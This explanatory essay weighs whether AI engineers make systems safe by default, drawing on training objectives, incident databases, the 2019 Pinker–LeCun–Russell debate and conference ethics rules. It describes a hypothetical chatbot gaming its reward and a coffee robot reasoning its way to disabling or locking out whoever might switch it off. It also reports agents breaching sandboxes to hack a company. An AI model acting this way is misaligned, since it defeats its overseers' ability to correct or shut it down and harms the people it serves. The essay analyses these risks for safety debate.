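# Do AI Engineers Build In Safety by Default? Research Intentions and the Failures of Deployed Systems

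## How a deep learning system gets its behaviour, and where safety can be lost

"Safe by default" is the view that competent engineers will make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe as a normal part of making them work. Many AI researchers hold it. If they are right, there is less need for a separate field of safety research, or for laws that force companies to do what they would do anyway. But companies following ordinary engineering practice will sometimes release harmful systems without anyone intending harm if the view is wrong. Judging it requires a rough understanding of how these systems get their behaviour, because engineers do not program that behaviour directly.

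### From training to release

Engineers build most current AI systems with deep learning. They set up a large network of simple mathematical operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers little by little until the network's outputs score well. The finished network is the model. If a model brakes for pedestrians or avoids inventing court cases, it is mostly because the scoring favoured that behaviour. Engineers don't write these rules into the model by hand.

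In the simplest setting the score is a loss, a number for how far a prediction lies from the right answer. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out the standard recipe. Given m training examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the training program searches for the function h with the smallest average loss:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

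Here L might be the squared difference between prediction and answer. Developers hope that a low average L on the training examples will mean a low average L on the cases the model handles later. Chatbots are first trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. A further round usually follows, in which human raters, another model or an automatic test score whole outputs, and the training program uses this score, called the reward signal, to make highly scored behaviour more likely.

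Engineers then evaluate the model offline by running it on a fixed set of examples and comparing its scores with those of the previous version. If the scores are good, the company may run an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The company then releases the new version to everyone, sometimes in stages.

People use a deployed system, which is the model together with the product, settings, staff and procedures around it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that safety is a property of this whole system and that nobody can judge it from the model alone. For instance, requiring a human reviewer to approve each of a system's recommendations is a safeguard only if the reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to refuse. They also point out that a system can pass single-question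 tests and still fail over a long conversation. Their paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common such failures are, but its argument for examining the whole system is sound.

### When the score rises and the result gets worse

A hypothetical water company puts a chatbot on its help page to solve customers' problems. Whether a problem has been solved is hard to measure, so the engineers reward the chatbot for each conversation that ends without a call to a member of staff. After training on this reward, the chatbot gives longer, vaguer replies and rarely mentions the telephone number. Some customers give up without calling, and the chatbot receives the same reward as if it had solved their problems.

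| Per 1,000 conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ended without staff | 600 | 800 |
| Solved by the chatbot | 540 | 500 |
| Solved by staff | 380 | 190 |
| Solved in all | 920 | 690 |

The measure the engineers chose rose by a third and the outcome the company wanted fell by a quarter, although no component broke. An offline evaluation that uses the same measure will score the new version higher, and so will an A/B test that counts conversations ending without staff. Asking customers a week later whether their water is back on would reveal the fall, if somebody thought to ask and somebody with the power to stop the release read the answers.

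Conversations ended without staff are a proxy objective here, meaning a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of what they want. A system's specification is the full statement of what it is supposed to do, expressed in training signals, rules and settings. A specification failure occurs when the system does what its training or settings reward, but this is not what its makers wanted. Reward hacking is a more acute form of specification failure, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

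A system with a well-chosen objective can still be unsafe. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a loss is an abstract distance between prediction and answer, and that errors of the same size may delay one user by a second and kill another. The training examples may come from different conditions than those the system will meet. Even if they come from the right conditions, they may include very few rare cases, and the model's behaviour in those cases then depends on the assumptions built into its design. The mathematical guarantees cover average results over many cases, so they do not assure a good result for a person who encounters the system once.

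For these reasons Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both risk, the expected harm from outcomes whose probabilities are known, and the uncertainty that remains where the probabilities are unknown. Minimising average loss addresses risk but not this uncertainty. To address the uncertainty, they borrow four kinds of remedy from older branches of engineering. Designers can remove the hazard, as when an airship flies without hydrogen. They can build in a margin beyond the expected load. They can make the system fail safely, as a fuse does; a model can decline to answer when its confidence is low and hand the case to a person. They can also surround the system with procedures such as audits, training and warnings. The fail-safe remedy is limited because a model's confidence is least reliable where its training data is sparse, which is also where a wrong answer is most likely to be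 unexpected.

The paper also shows how hard it is to say in advance which systems need such care. In 2016 it stated that unwanted outcomes in media recommendation, advertising and spam filtering were not typically safety hazards, because they caused no immediate and severe harm to people.

### Three meanings of "safe by default"

People who call AI safe by default may be making any of three claims. The first is that engineers want their systems to be safe and work towards that. The second is that engineers have methods that will make the system they are building safe. The third is that organisations release only systems that are actually safe.

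The same case can support one of these claims and refute another. At the water company everybody meant well, and asking customers whether their problem was solved is an old and cheap method, so the case is consistent with the claims about intention and knowledge. But it refutes the claim about release, because the company shipped the new version based on the wrong number. Suppose a different company builds a model, finds no way to make it safe and keeps it in the laboratory. That supports the claim about release and counts against the claim about knowledge. The argument that products will be safe because engineers are "neither fools nor villains" needs all three claims. Evidence of good intentions is usually the easiest to find, but it doesn't establish the other two.

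Knowledge is the hardest to judge fairly, since a hazard tends to look obvious once it has hurt somebody. One protection against hindsight is to check what researchers had published beforehand. In machine learning that largely means the papers of three annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Computer scientists publish much of their best work as peer-reviewed conference papers rather than in journals, and these three are the leading general venues for machine learning. Companies send their researchers to present, learn and recruit. At NeurIPS in 2017, a team largely from Google presented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Industry built over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to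 the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Many people who build products are therefore subject to whatever these conferences ask of authors about ethics.

### What incident records can show

One way to test the claim about release would be to count failures. The index's chapter *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed below 100. A separate OECD monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. The gap between the two totals suggests that the number depends heavily on how incidents are collected.

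Which incidents a database contains also depends on where its collectors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the roundup, had noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Some of the new entries concern events several years old. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

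Even a perfect count of harms would not give a failure rate. As Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, a rate also requires the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, and for nearly all uses of AI nobody knows that number. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may have become worse, reporting may have improved, or twice as many people may be using them. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

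*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of harmful incidents can rise while their rate falls. It examines conversations in which people in the United States brought up suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, a sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, the paper estimates that all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to about 12 million. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million. On these estimates, the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to roughly 33%.

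The estimate is rough and assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give it medium confidence. When they allowed for error in the inputs, use rose and harm per use fell in 58.6% of their simulated outcomes. Even so, someone with only the incident count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, when the better guess is that they were becoming less so.

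Incident records agree poorly with outside checks, where such checks exist. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues) used the AI Incident Database to infer which phase of growth or decline self-driving car incidents were in, and compared the result with the reports that California requires companies to file. Agreement was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger incident counts are also hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that AI companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes of troubling model behaviour, but the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

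Incident records can show that a kind of failure happens, and one confirmed failure is enough to refute a claim that engineers always prevent it. They are weaker evidence of what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases draw on news articles and voluntary reports, and lack the activity logs and system details an investigator needs to work out why something went wrong.

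That is why the cases that follow were chosen for their good documentation. They are not a random sample of deployed AI systems, so their proportions of failures to successes, or of quick repairs to slow ones, cannot be generalised to AI systems as a whole. They also share some of the biases of the public record. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that news coverage favours surprising or controversial incidents, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that it over-represents large, English-speaking companies. Failures that a team caught before release would be the best evidence for safety by default, but they seldom become public.

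Five questions apply to each deployed system:

1. What did its makers intend it to do?
2. Had published research already described the hazard?
3. Which check could have caught the problem?
4. How long did discovery and correction take?
5. Who bore the harm?

The answers bear on different claims. The relevance of the makers' intentions is obvious. If prior research and an available check show that the knowledge existed, and the organisation released the system without using it, the failure lies in the decision to release. A problem that a company finds and reverses within days is different evidence from one that runs for years, even if the original mistake was the same. Who bore the harm matters because the commercial case for safety by default assumes that unsafe products hurt the firms that sell them. At the invented water company, the harm fell on customers, who went without water, while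 the company's staff costs went down.

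## The 2019 argument over whether anyone would leave out the safeguards

In 2019, two well-known scientists defended the view that AI engineers build in safety by default. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, based his argument on the history of accidents. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, based his on the way engineers design machines. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most popular AI textbook, replied to both.

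### Pinker's case from the accident record

Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) disputes two fears about AI. The first is that a superintelligent machine would set out to dominate people. Pinker replied that being intelligent is different from wanting something. Humans compete for power because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and a machine without that history has no such motive. The second fear is that a machine would take its instructions too literally, for example by flooding a town when told to hold the water behind a dam at a certain level. Pinker called such stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what an instruction means. He argued that interpreting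 a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers cannot forget to install them.

Pinker's two replies are hard to reconcile. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine can understand exactly what people meant and still not have the goal of doing it. Russell made this point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued much as Pinker did. The machine may well know that its plan causes trouble for people, but if its objective leaves that trouble out, knowing about it won't change what the machine does.

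This objection does not refute Pinker's practical argument. He wrote that engineers develop AI step by step, as they do any other technology, testing it before use and continually adjusting it for safety. His evidence was that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their highs in the first half of the 20th century. If AI follows the same path, the claim that organisations release only safe systems will eventually be roughly true.

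Russell answered that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it, so citing that culture as a reason to ignore those people undermines it. He added that the same advanced societies had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. But Russell overstated Pinker's view by presenting it as a promise that safety culture will eliminate every serious risk from AI. Pinker wrote that prophets of disaster ignore how much safer technology has become.

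### Cars without brakes

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* opinion piece that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun's Facebook post about the piece led to a long argument in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps. The usual example is staying switched on, because a machine can't work toward its goal while it is off.

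Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Even without any built-in hatred or survival instinct, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. He wrote that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" to leave no way of adding terms when bad behaviour appeared. As further defences, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true,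 but he asked why anyone would be "so stupid as to not include brakes".

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, similarly asked why anyone would build a coffee robot without guidelines telling it that coffee is not worth a life. But she also called aligning machines with human values an open research challenge. Engineers may therefore intend to build in safeguards without knowing how. LeCun's car comparison obscures this difference between intention and ability, because car makers have long known how to build brakes.

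### The coffee robot in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows what each side got right. The robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, or 0 if the person switches it off first, which has probability p. Disabling the person reduces the robot's reward by c, say through lost time. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it disables the person, it is sure of the coffee and gets 1 − c. So the robot disables the person whenever c is less than p. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.001, the expected reward is 0.98 for leaving the person alone and 0.999 for disabling them. In Russell's version c is zero, so any chance of being switched off was enough to make disabling the person the better choice for the robot.

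Zador objected that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee, because they may retaliate. In this model, if retaliation adds a 5% chance of losing the coffee, c rises to about 0.05 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Zador was right that attacking is not always the best plan. But the risk of retaliation protects people only while the robot is vulnerable, and engineers who improve the robot may reduce that vulnerability.

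LeCun's remedy is more direct. Suppose the engineers subtract 10 from the reward whenever the robot disables a person. The attack now yields 1 − 0.001 − 10 = −9.001. Leaving the person alone yields at least 0 whatever the value of p, so the robot doesn't attack. Now suppose the robot can also keep everyone away from the switch by locking the kitchen door, which reduces its reward by 0.005.

| Robot's action | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty for disabling a person |
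|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Disables the person | 0.999 | −9.001 |
| Locks the kitchen door | 0.995 | 0.995 |

A penalty for disabling people does not apply to locking the door, so locking the door becomes the robot's best plan. If the engineers penalise that too, the robot may then do best by jamming the signal from a remote control. Each penalty covers an act that somebody thought of, and the robot then chooses the best act that nobody listed. Zador gave an example while arguing the other side, writing that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, who sided with Russell, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

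Russell's alternative was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear to them. In the coffee robot example, suppose the person reaches for the switch only when fetching the coffee would cause a harm worth −5, such as scalding a child the robot has not seen, and that this again happens with probability 0.02. The robot's objective includes such harms, but the robot cannot detect them. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is still 0.98. If it disables the person, it is sure to get the coffee but may cause the harm, so its expected value is 1 − (0.02 × 5) − 0.001 = 0.899. The robot now does better by letting the person switch it off, and the engineers never had to explicitly forbid disabling people. The result depends on the person having good reasons for using the switch and on the robot giving some weight to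 harms it cannot see.

### Repair after the event

Near the end of the exchange, LeCun said he thought both sides agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, that people must therefore be able to change a machine's objective, and that they must change it whenever bad effects appear. He expected mistakes, and recalled that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. But he rejected the idea that somebody would inadvertently build a machine that had both a bad objective nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

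This claim is weaker than the brakes question suggests, because it allows companies to release unsafe systems as long as they notice the harm and can repair it. Facebook had done this with the objective of its news feed, and LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from it. The claim offers little comfort to someone hurt before the repair, but it may fairly describe how engineering normally works.

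Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, tried to mediate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, given what was at stake. He then argued that repair might stop working as machines and organisations become more powerful. Weak agents make limited, local mistakes, but more powerful ones find it easier to exploit gaps in their rules, and each mistake does more harm, which leaves people less time to react. He also doubted that everybody would include safeguards, because some people would act stupidly or, more likely, greedily. Mallah had raised a similar worry, that people have strong reasons to make money from AI before making it safe enough.

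### What made cars and aircraft safer

Pinker credited "governments and engineers", not engineers alone, with reducing accidental deaths. They used accident statistics to write regulations, add devices and change designs. His figures also begin at the peak, when the dangerous technologies were already in wide use. The 95% fall from that peak shows that societies learned from accidents after people had suffered them.

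Automatic emergency braking shows how engineers and lawmakers shared the work of making cars safer. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recounts with some pride how neural networks for recognising images spread rapidly in 2013, and how within a few years cars were using them to detect a likely collision and brake. Europe then made the systems mandatory, and LeCun credits them with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions there. He does not separate the effect of the device from the effect of the law, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. But engineers had the brake before the law did, and only the law obliged every manufacturer to fit it. LeCun's 2019 list of early mistakes also included roads without speed limits, which car designers could not have set themselves.

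Learning of this kind is slow. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) gives the example of commercial aviation, where everybody has a strong interest in safety. The industry now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold. At a constant rate, the risk would have halved about every seven and a half years.

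Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts part of the case for safety by default. He agrees that customers who use AI for serious work need it to be safe and that companies will spend money to make it so, but he doubts they will do this in time. The move from the language models of 2019 to human-level AI could be like going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade, and markets and institutions adapt more slowly than that. Aviation also has a simple measure of success, a safe landing, whereas a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

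Barak adds an example from computer security, where knowing about a danger did not lead people to act on it. By 1996, researchers had found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. Barak argues that humanity could survive even a superintelligence with bad aims, but he thinks developers need to collect safety data and build monitoring into their systems now, because a later discovery will be of little use if nothing is in place to apply it.

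### What a bridge has that a chatbot lacks

Russell once remarked that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it "building bridges". A contributor to the 2017 forum discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* quotes the passage at length. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, has made the same comparison. He argues that reliability is as much a part of AI work as keeping a bridge up is part of bridge design.

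Russell meant the comparison as a criticism, though it sounds like support for safety by default. He said that AI engineers *should* think like bridge builders, and that aligning machines with what people want was a hard, unsolved problem that had not been part of the research agenda.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes describes what bridge builders have. Byrnes is a physicist who spent several years at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety. Some of his colleagues there built equipment that had to work the first time, including sensors for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's corona. They began by specifying exactly what the device had to do and under what conditions. They had a detailed model of how it worked, from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole, and the model predicted success. Then they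 tested the device under heat, vacuum, vibration and radiation. Even when it passed, they compared the measurements with the model's predictions, because a mismatch would reveal something they had failed to understand.

Engineers who use deep learning have plenty of test results but little other evidence about their systems, because nobody can calculate from a trained network's parameters how it will behave in a new situation.

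Byrnes is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. A bridge designer can write down the traffic and wind a bridge must withstand, but nobody can write the equivalent for a machine meant to found a company and run it for years, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Listing only what the machine must not do raises the coffee robot problem again. If the machine follows the letter of the list, it will find loopholes. If it reliably follows the spirit, the list needs only one entry, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build such a machine.

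One reader of the essay broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI but said his view may seem counterintuitive because AI companies already write very long specifications for their chatbots, covering topics from medical advice to weapons, and these grow as the models improve. Another reader was less persuaded and wanted engineers to aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as 99.99% success at resisting a certain kind of attack. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but useless at high speed in cold rain.

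Both readers have a good point about current products. An airline can state which refunds its chatbot may promise and test whether the chatbot complies. But Byrnes's car example also applies to current products, because customers ask questions that the tests did not include. He notes that after years of work nobody has made a language model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

### Crashes in cars that had brakes

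Pinker, LeCun and Russell argued about what engineers would put into a machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked instead at what had gone wrong when machines were put to use. They compared each of three technical safety problems from a widely cited 2016 list with real cases.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot engaged hit a truck near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The software had failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The car had brakes, and the driver could have overridden the software at any moment, but he did not act. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, named over-reliance on automation among the causes, a problem researchers had described in 1997. It also found that Tesla's monitoring of the steering wheel was an ineffective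 way to check the driver's attention. After Uber's fatal crash of 2018, the Board again looked beyond the software and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Raji and Dobbe add that both products were in effect undergoing a public trial and that failures were expected. Much of the testing took place on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part, whereas Pinker wrote that engineers test AI before they put it to use.

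Their medical case ended differently. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson system for recommending cancer treatments. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help, and the system could not adjust when evidence from only four lung cancer patients led doctors to treat the disease with a new drug. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the programme closed. The project was an engineering failure, but it also supports the case for safety by default, because the doctors kept a poor system away from patients it could have hurt.

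Raji and Dobbe draw three lessons. First, accidents come from mistakes in ordinary engineering work, such as building, integrating and maintaining a system, as well as from flaws in its theoretical design. Second, safety researchers need to develop and check their ideas against real cases, or they will misjudge how engineers make decisions and how other people affect the result. Third, the definition of an accident should include harm to anyone affected, even when the system did what its designers intended. Netflix, for instance, exposed customers' private viewing records while running a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. The company wanted more accurate recommendations, so good engineering would not have protected those customers.

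Raji and Dobbe write that official reports hardly ever blame a technical malfunction. They chose only a handful of cases, which cannot show how common each cause is, and past accidents are a poor guide to machines with new abilities. The Williston crash still exposes a gap in LeCun's question, because Tesla included brakes but relied on the driver to press them without making sure he was ready to.

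### LeCun and Pinker in 2026

LeCun has left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to run a start-up, and still has "zero concerns" about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. She also asked him about a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

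In 2019 LeCun asked who would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. By his own account, OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, has since built very bad safeguards. LeCun is a competitor and harsh critic of these labs, so his diagnosis calls for some caution. But if he is right, engineers knew how to prevent the incident and the company ran the agents anyway, which counts against the claim about release. His description of the agents also nearly defines specification failure, since they carried out their task and the result was not what OpenAI wanted. In 2019 he could play down this danger because essentially no AI system was autonomous, but he can no longer make that argument.

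He is not confident in the safety of today's chatbots either. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he regards large language models, the technology behind them, as intrinsically unsafe. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he would replace them with systems that pursue objectives within built-in guardrails and are therefore safe by construction, with risks comparable to those of air travel. If safety requires this new kind of AI, ordinary engineering does not make current systems safe. The guardrails also closely resemble the safeguard terms he proposed in 2019, so Russell's objection about unlisted harms still applies.

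Bengio's views have moved further. After several years as one of the field's most alarmed researchers, he told Goldman (2026) in January that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

In autumn 2026, Pinker argued publicly with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most such scenarios preposterous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that Pinker had doubted at each stage that AI would get much more capable, and that each new generation had proved him wrong. This weakens one part of the 2019 essay, where Pinker offered reassurance that AI could handle only narrow tasks requiring no abstract reasoning. An OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question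 about the mathematics of fluids. Pinker's argument from testing and accident statistics does not depend on AI staying weak, although Bengio's point about shrinking time for repair applies to it with more force as AI gets stronger.

Pinker's long essay that followed in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and he evidently takes AI safety seriously. He signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of weakening its safety pledges while racing to build AI that improves itself. The statement calls the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates the statement to 18 November, five days before his essay.

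His signature is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI companies make their products safe without outside pressure. It is consistent with his account of the 20th century, in which governments helped make products safer. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that, despite their tone, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

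## What machine learning conferences ask of authors, and what authors do

Machine learning researchers have also tried to regulate themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking all its authors what harm their work might do to society, and ICML and ICLR later wrote their own rules. The answers are evidence of whether engineers build in safety by default, because thousands of researchers, many employed by companies, had to write down what could go wrong. If engineers routinely think about harm, their papers should show some sign of it.

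### The broader impact statement of 2020

The new rule required a broader impact statement on the work's possible effects on society. The organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) recount in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

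It was unclear whether a poor statement could lead to a paper's rejection. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the official guidance conflicted. The conference promised in its list of frequently asked questions that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject a submission for ethical reasons.

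NeurIPS also introduced ethics flags that year, which let peer reviewers refer a paper's ethical problems for further review. The program chairs, who run the selection, sent a flagged paper to ethics advisers if its technical reviews were strong. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Ethics review therefore affected decisions on the papers it covered, but these were a small number compared with the 1,898 papers NeurIPS published that year.

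Prunkl and colleagues had a more basic worry, that NeurIPS questioned researchers after they had finished their work. A university's review board examines a study on human subjects before it starts, when the design can still change. Prunkl and colleagues also doubted that technical researchers could answer the question well without help. They cited an earlier British experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the possible harms of their projects. Most of the applicants listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

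### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The mean length was 169 words, about seven sentences, and the shortest statements were just "Not applicable". To count opt-outs, the team assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 papers, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs, although 74 of the short statements were hard to classify.

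The subject of the paper made a large difference:

| Main subject | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

The conference had told theorists that they could skip the exercise, and three-quarters of them wrote something anyway, so the high opt-out rates in theory and optimisation (the study of how to find the best values for a model's adjustable numbers) don't reflect very badly on those fields. Authors opted out on 7% of papers written entirely by people in industry and 11% of purely academic papers, though the industry figure is based on only eight opt-outs.

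However, writing a statement is weak evidence that an author thought carefully. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, in which the majority spent less than two hours on the statement. Ashurst and colleagues add that just under half spent less than one hour. They also counted words and found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". They call this measure crude because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements closely, also found authors who discussed only benefits.

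Some authors were more perceptive. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one team that described the problem with proxy objectives, warning that a designer who chooses an inappropriate target could cause "unexpected behavior in the real world". Another team wrote that practitioners may struggle to predict what an algorithm will do once deployed. The most common worries in the 300 statements were bias (24% of statements), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%).

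Even in adversarial machine learning, a field devoted to attacks, few papers discussed the ethics of their own research. The field studies inputs designed to fool a model, such as a road sign altered so that a car misreads it. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined 91 papers from this field, 88 of which had impact statements. Thirteen mentioned effects on society other than security, and five considered whether doing the research was itself ethical.

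The longest of the 1,898 statements, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use at length, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. OpenAI began offering commercial access to GPT-3 the same year, so this is a clear case of a company examining hazards before it sold a system. The case supports the claim that engineers want their systems to be safe, and it shows that they can find some of the dangers when a company pays people to look. But the paper was exceptional. Without it, the average length of statements in natural language processing papers falls from 340 words to 223.

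### A checklist instead

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Ashurst and colleagues report that the 2021 chairs had concluded from a survey and other discussions that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS (2021) replaced the statement with a checklist on responsible research, which the chairs developed with dozens of researchers and tested beforehand. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. This discussion could now appear anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for it, which authors could use for something else.

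In August, NeurIPS (2021) added ethics guidelines on topics including personal information and bias in datasets. That year's ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection.

The checklist has since become more specific. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the guidance that accompanied the 2024 question on broader impacts. Under the guidance, authors should consider harm from misuse, from a technology that gives wrong results, and from one that works correctly and is used as intended. The imaginary water company's chatbot belongs in the last category, because it did exactly what its training rewarded. The guidance also lists possible remedies, including ways to monitor how a system learns from feedback. So by 2024 the checklist prompted every NeurIPS author to think about specification failure, though it does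 not use the term.

The question demands little of authors, who may still answer "No". *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, gives that answer and explains that it mentions a benefit, making it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results, but does not address any negative effects. A statistics paper may have few negative effects to report, and answering "No" is more candid than making up a risk.

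### The rules in 2026

The three conferences now ask authors for different things. The latest ICLR rules are for the 2027 conference, for which authors submitted papers in September 2026.

| Conference | What authors must provide about effects on society | Space |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Answers to the checklist, with no separate section | Any discussion in the main text counts towards the page limit |
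| ICML 2026 | An impact statement, for which a stock sentence is often enough | Outside the page limit |
| ICLR 2027 | Agreement to a code of ethics; a statement is optional | Up to one page outside the limit |

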